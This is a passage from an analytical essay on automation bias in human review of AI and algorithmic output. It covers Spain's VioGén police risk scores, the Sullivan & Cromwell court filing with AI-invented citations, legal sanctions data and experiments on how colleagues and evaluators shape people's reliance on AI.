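The Spanish figure comes from a 2014 work by Zurita, which is cited in both the developers' book and *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish foundation that examines algorithms. In 2024, the New York Times attributed a figure of about 95% to officials, without giving a date for the measurement. The 2014 figure predates the new versions of the form that the ministry introduced in 2016 and 2019, and the new protocol it introduced in 2025.

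The 2025 protocol also abolished the lowest level, "no apparent risk", because some women at that level had later suffered serious assaults. In 2021 about 45% of active cases were at that level. Officers no longer have to override the software to move a woman from that level to low risk, so even a current acceptance rate would not be comparable with the old one.

Eticas concluded from the 95% that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their decisions to the system. That may be true, but the rate alone does not show it. In a simplified example, three police forces each assess 2,000 women and change 100 scores, and each score is either right or wrong.

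| Police force | Wrong scores | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores changed | Wrong scores accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful officers | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate software, changes made at random | 100 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Poor software, careful but rare changes | 400 | 100 | 0 | 300 |

Officers in all three forces accept 95% of the software's scores. In the first force, nobody over-relies on the software. In the second, officers catch almost none of its errors. In the third, every change they make is correct, but they miss three quarters of the errors.

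An officer may also have thought about the case and reached the same conclusion as the software. Officers influence the score before they see it, because they decide how to record what the woman said. They can redo the form for up to 72 hours before it becomes final, so an officer who thinks the level is too low could gather more evidence, change some answers and get a higher score without recording an override. If officers do this, the acceptance rate makes them look more passive than they are.

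### How good the scores are

The best available evidence indicates that VioGén's scores are informative but miss many dangerous cases. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women killed by partners or former partners after an assessment. VioGén had rated 55 of them, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk. If the scores carried no information, one would expect at least 81 of the 98 to have had those ratings, because 83% of all active cases did in 2024 and the share was higher in earlier years. The comparison is rough, since the ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner.

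Still, more than half of these women were at the levels with the least protection. A higher score does not guarantee safety either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who died in a fire at her home. Police then arrested her former partner.

Killings are too rare to show how accurate the scores are overall. Repeat violence is more common, and the ministry's figures show that 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. These are not error rates, because a low risk is not zero. Overestimated risk is even harder to measure. If police guard a woman rated at high risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

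The developers tested the 2016 form again on 7,147 new complaints and found that it still predicted repeat violence and its severity. Eticas points out that people who helped build VioGén or who work for the ministry or the police have done most of the research on it. Eticas asked for the data but never received it. Studies of the form's accuracy also don't show whether officers would notice when it is wrong.

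Whether officers can notice a wrong score depends on what they have found out about the case. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén scored her risk as low, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. Her neighbours told The New York Times that police had not interviewed them. Nor had police interviewed staff at her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. An officer who has not spoken to anyone else has little reason to disagree when prompted to confirm the score. This is one case, which reporters chose because it ended in a killing, but it suggests that most of the checking would have to happen in interviews before that prompt.

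Eticas interviewed 31 women who had been through the process. It found them through a support network for survivors, so they may not be typical. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire, and some were in shock or did not understand the questions. About a third said nobody had told them their score. The 2025 protocol requires police to tell a woman her level and the main reasons for it, and to record that they have done so. If they do, she can object to a score that leaves out something important, which makes errors easier to find and gives the officer a stronger reason to look for them.

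### Separating agreement from deference

Changes in workload would be a good test of whether officers accept scores to save effort. If officers accepted more scores when they were busier, while the software and the mix of cases stayed the same, the increase would be difficult to explain as honest agreement. Eticas cites a 2020 work by Estévez Mendoza for the claim that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. It gives no figures, and the pandemic may also have changed which women came to the police.

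Police could also ask a second officer to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends that people give their own decision before they see the AI's. They might still change it, since the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment abandoned a third of their correct first impressions after receiving wrong advice. But the police force would know how often its officers had changed their minds and in which direction.

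More overrides would not necessarily protect women better. According to Eticas, the designers of the 2016 form set its cut-offs partly to match the resources available for protection. If officers moved many women up a level, each woman at that level might get less protection, including those the software had correctly put there. Francisco Javier Curto, a commander of the military police in Seville, said that about 20 new cases arrive every day and that protecting every victim would be impossible with his staff and budget. A single officer can reasonably raise a doubtful score to be safe, but if every officer did so, the force would lose much of the benefit of having scores.

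### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

The strongest evidence that public officials can resist wrong scores comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners use a risk score to help decide whether the county should investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

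This finding is evidence against the claim that people always accept wrong output when overriding it takes extra effort. It also avoids the problem with acceptance rates, because the researchers could compare the displayed score with the score that the software should have shown. However, it does not show that screeners caught every error.

Their working conditions probably helped. A screener hears the allegations and can look up the family's history as part of the job, so comparing the score with that information takes little extra effort. With the override cost of 300 used above, a check prevents an average loss of 8 minutes, which easily justifies a 2-minute check but not a 10-minute one. Some of the wrong scores may also have plainly contradicted the records. A Spanish officer whose only source is an exhausted woman late at night has much less to compare the score with.

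Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and were no more likely to follow the algorithm.

That is good evidence against a special deference to machines. But it does not show that people checked the advice, since someone who accepts everything from both sources would produce the same result. The participants also had no queue of cases and no supervisor. If working conditions cause people to accept advice unchecked, an experiment without those conditions should show little of it, and a hurried official should also accept a colleague's advice unchecked.

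In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm in wrongly accusing thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If they are right, a widely publicised failure can change how officials treat advice, at least for a while.

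In the more recent *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which a judge received a risk assessment for some defendants and not for others. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, and following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions. Overriding it was often the right choice. A judge at a bail hearing has evidence about the defendant besides the score, and would not be expected to apologise for disagreeing with it.

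## Law firms whose review missed invented citations

At a large law firm, several people are supposed to check a document before it reaches a judge. The lawyer who drafts it checks the sources, colleagues compare each citation with the original, and a partner signs. This hierarchical validation of finished work should catch what one tired person misses. In April 2026, it failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms.

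### The Prince Global Holdings motion

The firm represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings and 29 related companies registered in the British Virgin Islands. US prosecutors accuse the group's chairman, Chen Zhi, of running compounds in Cambodia where captive workers defrauded people around the world. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion with a federal bankruptcy court in New York. It asked the court to protect the companies' American assets and let the liquidators demand documents, and to grant part of this before hearing the other side.

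Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors and told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge in a letter of 18 April. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, wrote that he had learned of the errors two days earlier and that they included AI "hallucinations". He attached a schedule with 42 entries, some of which correct several mistakes. Half the entries concern the motion, and the rest concern five other documents in the case.

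Many of the mistakes were small. For example, the motion cited a real case, *Soundview Elite*, with the wrong volume, page and year. More seriously, it quoted the Bankruptcy Code as permitting relief "on an ex parte basis" (without hearing the other side), which was part of what the firm was asking for. The other side objected that the Code contains no such permission, and the firm deleted the sentence.

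The firm had strict rules against this. Lawyers could use generative AI only after completing two training modules, and the firm tracked who had done so. The training warned about invented citations and told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify AI output violated firm policy, and the office manual also required lawyers to check every citation.

Dietderich wrote that lawyers had not followed these rules, and that the firm's ordinary citation review had then missed the AI's errors and others that people had made. In Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026), Joe Patrice writes that a junior lawyer in such a review is meant to print out the cases and check them line by line, and a mid-level lawyer then does the same. He argues that lawyers take a "slightly lighter red pen" to a draft when AI has produced more of it.

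That is plausible, but the schedule suggests a different problem, which is that the review missed errors even where no AI was involved. The firm does not believe that AI caused the errors behind the 21 entries for the other documents, and its reviewers missed those too. This is hard to confirm from outside, because the entries include corrected titles for a United Nations report and an Amnesty International report, and language models also get titles wrong.

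The opponents found the invented citations that the firms' own reviewers missed. Every error they found helped them by damaging the motion they were fighting, whereas a colleague of the drafter who finds an error mostly gets extra work.

### The court's response

Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on 23 April, the day after a hearing, in *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*. The opinion does not mention AI or sanctions. It relies on *Soundview Elite*, now cited with the correct volume and page. In June the court recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, and the firm still presented itself as the liquidators' counsel in *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

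So the errors did not cause the client to lose the motion. Patrice wrote that they delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks, and two weeks did pass between the filing and the ruling. But the opponents also fought the motion on its substance, so the judge might have needed that time anyway.

The motion's "emergency" label is weak evidence that the deadline was to blame, because it describes the relief the firm wanted rather than how long its lawyers had to write. A court had appointed the liquidators on 9 January, three months before the filing, and the opponents cited that gap as proof that nothing was urgent. The liquidators' counsel answered that they had been waiting for regulatory licences, and Glenn accepted that the relief was urgent. These facts don't show whether the lawyers drafted the motion over several weeks or in one night, and Dietderich did not offer time pressure as an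 excuse.

The firm has not disclosed who was responsible or whether it disciplined anyone, Legal Cheek reported. It also did not name the AI tool, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. It is unclear how many people reviewed the motion or whether any of them opened the cases it cited. The filing is good evidence that layers of review can fail at a rich firm with strict rules, but without these details it is hard to explain why they failed.

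### How many filings, and whose

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, used the database's own file to count that people without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The rest mostly involved experts, judges and prosecutors. The database does not record the size of a lawyer's firm, so it cannot show how often large firms with several layers of review make these mistakes.

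Entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. The growth may have stopped. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research that found fewer cases worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. This is consistent with a record year if the first quarter had enough cases.

These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) adds that we see only the cases where someone got caught and the court reported it. A judge can also rule on a corrected filing without mentioning AI, as Glenn did.

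The type of error affects which reviewers can catch it. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were cases that did not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up. That is also the only way to know that a citation is real, because no lawyer knows all past cases, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A partner who reads a brief very carefully for the quality of its argument may therefore still have almost no chance of noticing an invented case.

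Invented citations can also get past review in a judge's office. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order that a federal judge in Mississippi issued after a law clerk had used AI. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist and attributed statements to fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 an appeals court assigned the case to another judge.

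### Why three reviewers can miss more than one

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70% of errors. Three such reviewers working independently miss 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if each relies on the other two and so catches only 30%, together they miss 34.3% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which is more than the 30% that one careful reviewer misses.

| Reviewers | Each one catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
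| One, careful | 70% | 30% |
| Three, careful and independent | 70% | 2.7% |
| Three, each relying on the others | 30% | 34.3% |
| Three, careful but with a shared blind spot | 70% | about 20% |

Three reviewers together catch more errors than the careful one if each catches more than about 33% of them. Professionals could fall below even this low rate for sensible reasons, as the accounts office from the first section shows. At 95% accuracy, a 10-minute check there caught 80% of errors and prevented an average loss of 20 minutes, so a clerk working alone would always check and would miss 20% of the errors.

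Now give each invoice to three clerks, each of whom suffers the same loss as before if an error gets past all of them. One clerk's check makes a difference only when both colleagues have missed the error. If each colleague catches a share x of errors, the check prevents an average loss of

20 × (1 − x)²

minutes. If the colleagues always check, x is 0.8 and the result is 0.8 minutes, so a third check is a waste of time. If they never check, it is the full 20 minutes and the clerk should check. When all three behave alike, they settle at the point where the result equals the 10 minutes that a check takes, which happens when each catches about 29% of errors. About 35% of errors then get through, compared with 20% for the clerk working alone. The three clerks still make about 1.1 checks per invoice between them, so the office does slightly more checking and gets a worse result.

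Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. The office could solve it by naming one clerk who must do the check, which brings the share of missed errors back to 20%. If all three clerks believed that nobody else was checking, they would all check and miss only 0.8%, but colleagues in one office would soon learn that the others were checking too. A law firm differs because its reviewers work one after another and the partner who signs takes more of the blame. The last reviewer might therefore check harder, or might assume that two people have already opened every cited case.

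Reviewers can also miss the same errors without relying on each other. In the last row of the table, one error in five is of a kind nobody checks for, such as a quotation that looks right until someone opens the case. Each reviewer catches seven eighths of the other errors, or 70% of the total. Adding reviewers hardly helps, because they all miss the same fifth.

A firm can test whether a second review adds anything by having two people list the errors in a draft separately. If each person lists 14 errors and 10 of them are on both lists, they have found 18 in total, and the draft probably contains about 20 (14 × 14 ÷ 10). This estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kind of error. The firm could detect that by planting a few false quotations in a draft, as long as somebody reliably removes them before filing.

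A review also covers only the version the reviewer saw. In a Louisiana case that AFP describes, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them, then treated the problem as solved and filed the result without reading it through. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the decisions.

### What people have to answer for

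Firms usually try to make a review more careful by holding somebody accountable for it, and experiments suggest that this can work, depending on what the person is accountable for. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants in a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants had a reason to check because checking could improve what they were accountable for. A lawyer who is accountable mainly for filing on time lacks that reason, and may prefer not to check because it takes time.

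In another flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues describe, crews who decided together were as prone to automation bias as people who decided alone. If two people each missed 30% of errors independently, the pair should miss only 9%. A pair that still misses 30% is performing as though each person caught only about 45%, or as though both missed the same errors. Crew members talk to each other, so one person's confidence in the machine could easily spread to the other. In the same study, participants who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify did better than those only prompted to verify.

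Kupfer and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants chose job applicants using a dashboard that displayed an imperfect AI's recommendations. Some participants received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. Those who knew about possible errors checked more than the group with general information. The researchers had predicted that those told about their responsibility would also check more, but they did not. Participants who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

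These results fit the reviewer's inequality reasonably well. A warning about errors lowers a person's estimate of r, the AI's accuracy, which makes checking look more valuable. Telling people they are responsible does not change what happens to them if they are wrong, so L stays the same. Participants may also have felt responsible already. Holding people accountable for accuracy probably has more effect because they expect somebody to look at their decisions afterwards.

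Sullivan & Cromwell's training repeatedly warned lawyers about invented citations. Warning people about errors worked in the applicant experiment, but it evidently wasn't enough for this motion. One possible reason is that Kupfer and colleagues' participants learned about the errors during a single exercise, whereas a lawyer may have finished the modules months before the motion and seen many correct citations since.

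In a recent Delaware case, accountability amounted to little more than a signature. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. One was local counsel, a lawyer based in the district who works on a case with colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two but not on him.

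The local lawyer was fully accountable for the filing, but with minutes left before the deadline, he could only sign it or miss the deadline. Like the insurance doctors who signed denials in batches, he supplied the signature that the procedure required. Accountability makes people check when they expect errors to be discovered and traced to them, and when they receive the document early enough to correct it. A firm that wants a real second review therefore has to give the drafter a deadline that leaves the reviewer time to check.

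### Whether sanctions help

Courts mostly punish the lawyer who signed, with good reason, because a firm could otherwise blame a contractor or the software. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors* that Canada's Alberta Court of Appeal held a lawyer ultimately responsible for invented citations in a document that an outside contractor had drafted.

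The penalties are usually small. Vaquill AI counts 587 American entries involving lawyers, of which 158 include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. A few of the sums are much larger, up to about $110,000. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case by ruling against a lawyer's side, and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

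A typical fine is too small to justify the checking it is meant to encourage. Suppose checking every citation in a brief takes five hours and the lawyer values that time at $300 an hour, or $1,500 in total. Even if the check caught every error, avoiding a $3,000 fine would justify it only if the lawyer expected to be fined more than half the times they skipped it. Few lawyers can think the risk is that high. When lawyers bill by the hour, the client pays for the check, so the obstacle is more likely to be the deadline, the tedium or a client who objects to the bill.

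Publicity is probably the bigger penalty. Sullivan & Cromwell's letter made news in several countries, and a firm with such high fees has a lot to lose from looking careless. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility ends up "in tatters", although some still win on the merits. But invented citations only get publicity if someone finds them, and most opponents have less money to spend on checking citations than the parties in the Prince case.

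It is unclear from the numbers whether sanctions deter anyone. A New York court fined two lawyers $5,000 in 2023 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case of invented citations, and such cases involving lawyers multiplied over the next three years. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, so there might have been more cases without the fines. The fall in cases in 2026 could reflect fear of sanctions, better tools or judges no longer writing about the problem.

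Sanctions do seem useful for getting errors corrected. Several courts have said that they would have punished a lawyer less if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly. Such leniency slightly lowers the loss from being caught, and so the incentive to check beforehand, but it gives lawyers a reason to warn the court before a judge relies on a false citation. Dietderich sent his letter two days after he learned of the errors, which is what these courts want lawyers to do.

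Since fines add little to L, it may be easier to reduce the effort of checking, and UNC Law Library notes that automated citation checkers can help. A program that searches for every cited case could find most invented ones almost immediately, and LawDistrict's figures suggest that invented cases make up about half of the errors. The program would not catch real cases that are misdescribed, and a reviewer who sees that it has confirmed every citation may feel even less need to open the cases. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. This adds only a sentence to each filing, and a lawyer can write that sentence without having checked.

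## What colleagues and managers expect

A reviewer can check less carefully just because colleagues might catch the same errors, as in the law firm calculation. Colleagues and managers also notice who accepts the AI's answers and who questions them, and a manager may decide the reviewer's next promotion. A reviewer may therefore follow the AI because others do, or because the employer has endorsed it, even where nobody requires a written reason for overriding it.

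### The choice that needs defending

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five had systems that scheduled their work or recommended decisions. A director of recruiting in the last group said that the team starts from the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagrees has to explain why to the team. Once the recommendation appears, the director said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

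This is the override cost j from the Spanish police example, except that the person explains the override to colleagues instead of on a form. The explanation may take only a few minutes, but being wrong after disagreeing with both the software and the team could hurt for much longer.

Doctors in the same study described the opposite expectation. They also received recommendations, but they saw judging and overriding them as part of the job, and a radiologist called the human the "gold standard". A crew member at a multinational chain said that when someone comes in to check whether staff are following the automated schedule, they follow it for a while, then go back to doing what they prefer. The employer's endorsement evidently did not persuade the crew, and because they ignored the system together, none of them had to answer to colleagues for it.

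These accounts describe how work feels, not how often the recruiting team accepted a bad recommendation. Only two of the 16 people worked with recommendations that their organisation expected them to follow. Each kind of expectation also came from a different sector, so Lee and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the expectation from the other differences between a hospital and a recruiting department. They did not interview the people who designed the systems or decided to introduce them.

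### Hiding reliance from an evaluator

A field experiment found pressure in the other direction. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and analysed the work of 449. For each image, workers gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could switch if the two differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

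The job paid $10. Workers knew the company would invite 30% of them back at double the pay, guided by scores from a human resources specialist. For 150 workers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the other 299, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist had been told to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so in principle switching should not have counted against anyone.

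| Almog's experiment | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct at the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 images, a worker whose reliance on the AI was visible to the specialist switched to the AI's answer about two fewer times, and got one or two fewer answers right, than a worker whose reliance was hidden. Accuracy before seeing the AI's answers did not differ significantly. Nobody in the experiment was more accurate alone than the AI. Always taking its answer would have produced 42 or 43 correct answers, compared with 38 or 39 for workers whose reliance was visible.

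Workers under observation rejected more of the AI's answers but were no better at choosing which ones to reject. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches to the AI's answer in the group whose reliance was hidden, that group's average gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the observed group's gain of 20.3. Workers had little to check the AI against, since looking at a blurred image again doesn't make it clearer.

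Almog's explanation is that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgement. After the task, they chose whether the company's public feedback should praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Among workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those who learned that the feedback would also say whether they had used the AI more than average. The company also reminded the second group that heavy reliance might worry future employers, so the visibility of their AI use may not explain the whole difference. But in a later questionnaire that offered no pay for the answers, workers ranked confidence last among the three qualities for jobs in general and first for jobs with AI.

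Their fear had some basis. Almog had 93 of the rehired workers score other workers' records, with a bonus that depended partly on their eventual partner's accuracy. On average, each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a record's score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered the score slightly more than one more wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew they had good track records did not change how they behaved. Some said it made them think the specialist would expect more of them.

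### When using AI looks competent

Almog's model of the worker's choice allows for pressure in either direction. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in their own answer. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when p is below κ. If the evaluator also cares about reliance, the worker switches when

p < κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured against the value of one correct answer. With an 85% accurate AI and no penalty, a worker should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure. With the penalty of 0.36 that the rehired workers applied, they should switch only when they are less than 49% sure. Someone who is 70% sure keeps an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

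When λ is negative, the evaluator rewards reliance. If each switch earns 0.10, the threshold rises to 95%, and a worker who is 90% sure of the right answer still switches to the AI's. Accuracy falls whether the evaluator penalizes or rewards reliance. Almog tested only the first case, so the second remains a prediction, but some employers have begun to reward use. At a firm described in *When Less Is More* (2026), a requirement to make 200 queries led many employees to try its AI assistant for the first time, but it is unclear whether they used it for their work or just to meet the requirement.

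The recruiting director and the freelancers may both have wanted to look competent. The recruiter's colleagues treated agreement with the AI as normal, while the freelancers expected an evaluator to see it as weakness. The order of events may also matter, because Almog's workers had to commit to an answer first, so relying on the AI meant visibly changing their minds. When the AI's recommendation comes first, as it did for the recruiter, agreeing with it looks like any other decision and only disagreement is noticeable.

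Making reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer, as Ujué Agudo recommends, would show when they defer to it and would probably make them defer less. That would not always improve the results, because in Almog's experiment the AI was usually right when it and the person disagreed.

### Being wrong in company

People may also follow a group because a shared mistake is easier to bear. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked people in Britain to imagine that they had just joined a consulting firm and had to write a market analysis. They were told that their manager or their colleagues usually turned to either an AI tool or a senior analyst for help. In the story, they then did the same or the opposite, and the client complained about the report.

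Participants reported more regret when they had gone against the usual practice. They also regretted using the AI more than asking the analyst, but less so where using the AI was normal. The researchers expected a manager's example to cause more regret than colleagues' example, but found no significant difference.

In the inequality from the first section, regret and blame are part of L, the reviewer's loss from an error. If everyone in the accounts office passes invoices unchecked, a clerk who misses an error has acted as anyone there would, so L is smaller and the clerk has less reason to check. The experiment supports this only indirectly. Participants read a story in which their actions were already decided, and it concerned where to ask for help, not whether to check the answer. The regret they imagined over an invented client may also differ from what they would feel over a real one.

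Colleagues can also help a reviewer resist an AI's advice. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people received advice from an AI while deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative. When they always saw another person's opinion too, they accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effect was larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. It was similar when the researchers said the second opinion came from another AI, which suggests that the disagreement mattered more than its source.

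In a third experiment, participants could choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because people who choose to ask may differ from people who don't. Still, it suggests that a colleague reviewers can consult about doubtful cases is more useful than one who comments on everything.

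### The employer's approval

An employer that buys an AI tool, puts its name on it and tells staff to use it seems to vouch for its quality. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to AI systems that organisations offer to customers, patients or employees. They argue that promoting a tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked.

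The argument is plausible but almost untested. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of such systems and noted that researchers have barely studied the effect of displaying an organisation's brand on the interface. None of the 18 studies in their summary table varied whether an organisation had endorsed the AI.

Relying on an endorsement can be sensible. Suppose the accounts clerk guesses that the software is right 95% of the time, but the company tests it on its own invoices and finds that it is right 99% of the time. By the earlier arithmetic, the clerk now has good reason to stop checking. But a company may approve software because it stores data securely or came with an existing contract. A clerk who takes that approval as evidence of accuracy has misjudged the AI. In either case, a clerk who passes a wrong invoice can say that they used the tool the company chose.

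Organisations often endorse an AI but warn that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for such general warnings. In one randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In the experiment on choosing job applicants described earlier, people who knew about possible errors checked more. These findings are compatible, because someone can check more and still accept the same advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail look more promising, since people can use them to decide which answers to check.

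People say they care more about the accuracy of AI tools at work than in their personal lives. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports an online survey from September 2024 in which 170 people answered questions about both settings. Accuracy was "extremely important" to 24.1% of respondents at work and to 8.8% in personal life. The shares who called it either "very" or "extremely" important were 67.0% and 32.9%.

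The survey doesn't show that people check AI output more carefully at work, because wanting an accurate tool is different from being willing to check its output. The survey left "accuracy" undefined, but Besanson and Todeschini interpret it as being right often enough to use without frequent, burdensome checking. On that reading, someone might demand accuracy to avoid having to check. Respondents who relied more heavily on AI at work were less likely to set a higher standard there than at home. They may have relied on AI because they could already tolerate errors, or become more tolerant by relying on it.

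### A simulated workforce

If each person who accepts AI output unchecked makes the next person less likely to check, a small change in habits could spread through an office. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated this with 400 software agents over 100 rounds. The simulation shows what could happen if people followed its rules, but provides no evidence that they do.

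In each round, an agent can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. A correct result scores 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. The effort of solving or checking counts against the score. Agents start without knowing how good the AI is, and they learn whether an answer was right by checking it. If they accept it unchecked, they get a weaker and overly favourable impression of the AI, so agents who stop checking learn less about its mistakes.

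Agents usually, but not always, choose the option that looks best to them. Suppose an agent thinks the AI is wrong 40% of the time. It expects to spot 80% of those errors and, after spotting one, to solve the task correctly 60% of the time. Checking then adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192 to its expected score. If checking takes effort worth 0.15, it is slightly better than accepting the AI's answer unchecked, and the agent checks about three times for every two times it accepts without checking.

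Biswas then adds social proof, the tendency to treat what others do as a sign of what is normal. The agent gets a bonus for accepting AI output unchecked, equal to s times the share of its neighbours who did so in the last round. If s is 0.3 and half the neighbours accepted output unchecked, the bonus is 0.15. The agent then accepts output unchecked about three times for every time it checks, and its neighbours see that in the next round. If all of them come to accept output unchecked, the ratio rises to about 13 to one.

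In the full simulation, with a poor AI and hard tasks, agents checked 29% of the time without social proof. As social proof (s) rose to 0.6, checking fell to 0.2%. Biswas calls anything below 1% a collapse. The decline was gradual, which would make it harder to notice in a real office.

Learning from one another did not have this effect on its own. When agents could see how the AI had performed for their neighbours, their opinions of it converged, but average over-reliance stayed the same. When agents instead copied their neighbours' opinions, the best-connected agents had more influence, and over-reliance fell somewhat if those agents started out the most sceptical.

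Biswas tried three remedies with s set to 0.3. In the table, regret is the average value an agent loses by not making the best available choice.

| Simulated workplace | How often agents check | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see others accepting unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking takes a quarter of the effort | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social proof is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Agents also see others checking, with a strong bonus for joining them | 100% | 0.07 |

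Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. But this ranking depends largely on the size of each remedy. The bonus for checking when all neighbours check was 1.0, as much as a perfectly correct answer is worth and more than three times the largest bonus for accepting unchecked. With weaker bonuses, checking recovered only partly. Making checks easier saved about 0.11 in effort on a task of average difficulty, and eliminating the effort would have saved only 0.15. In Biswas's sensitivity analysis for a poor AI and hard tasks, the effort of checking influenced over-reliance more than any other factor tested.

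The more useful result concerns where social pressure falls. In the accounts office, suppose that checking while everyone else accepts feels as unpleasant to the clerk as g extra minutes of work. Checking then pays when
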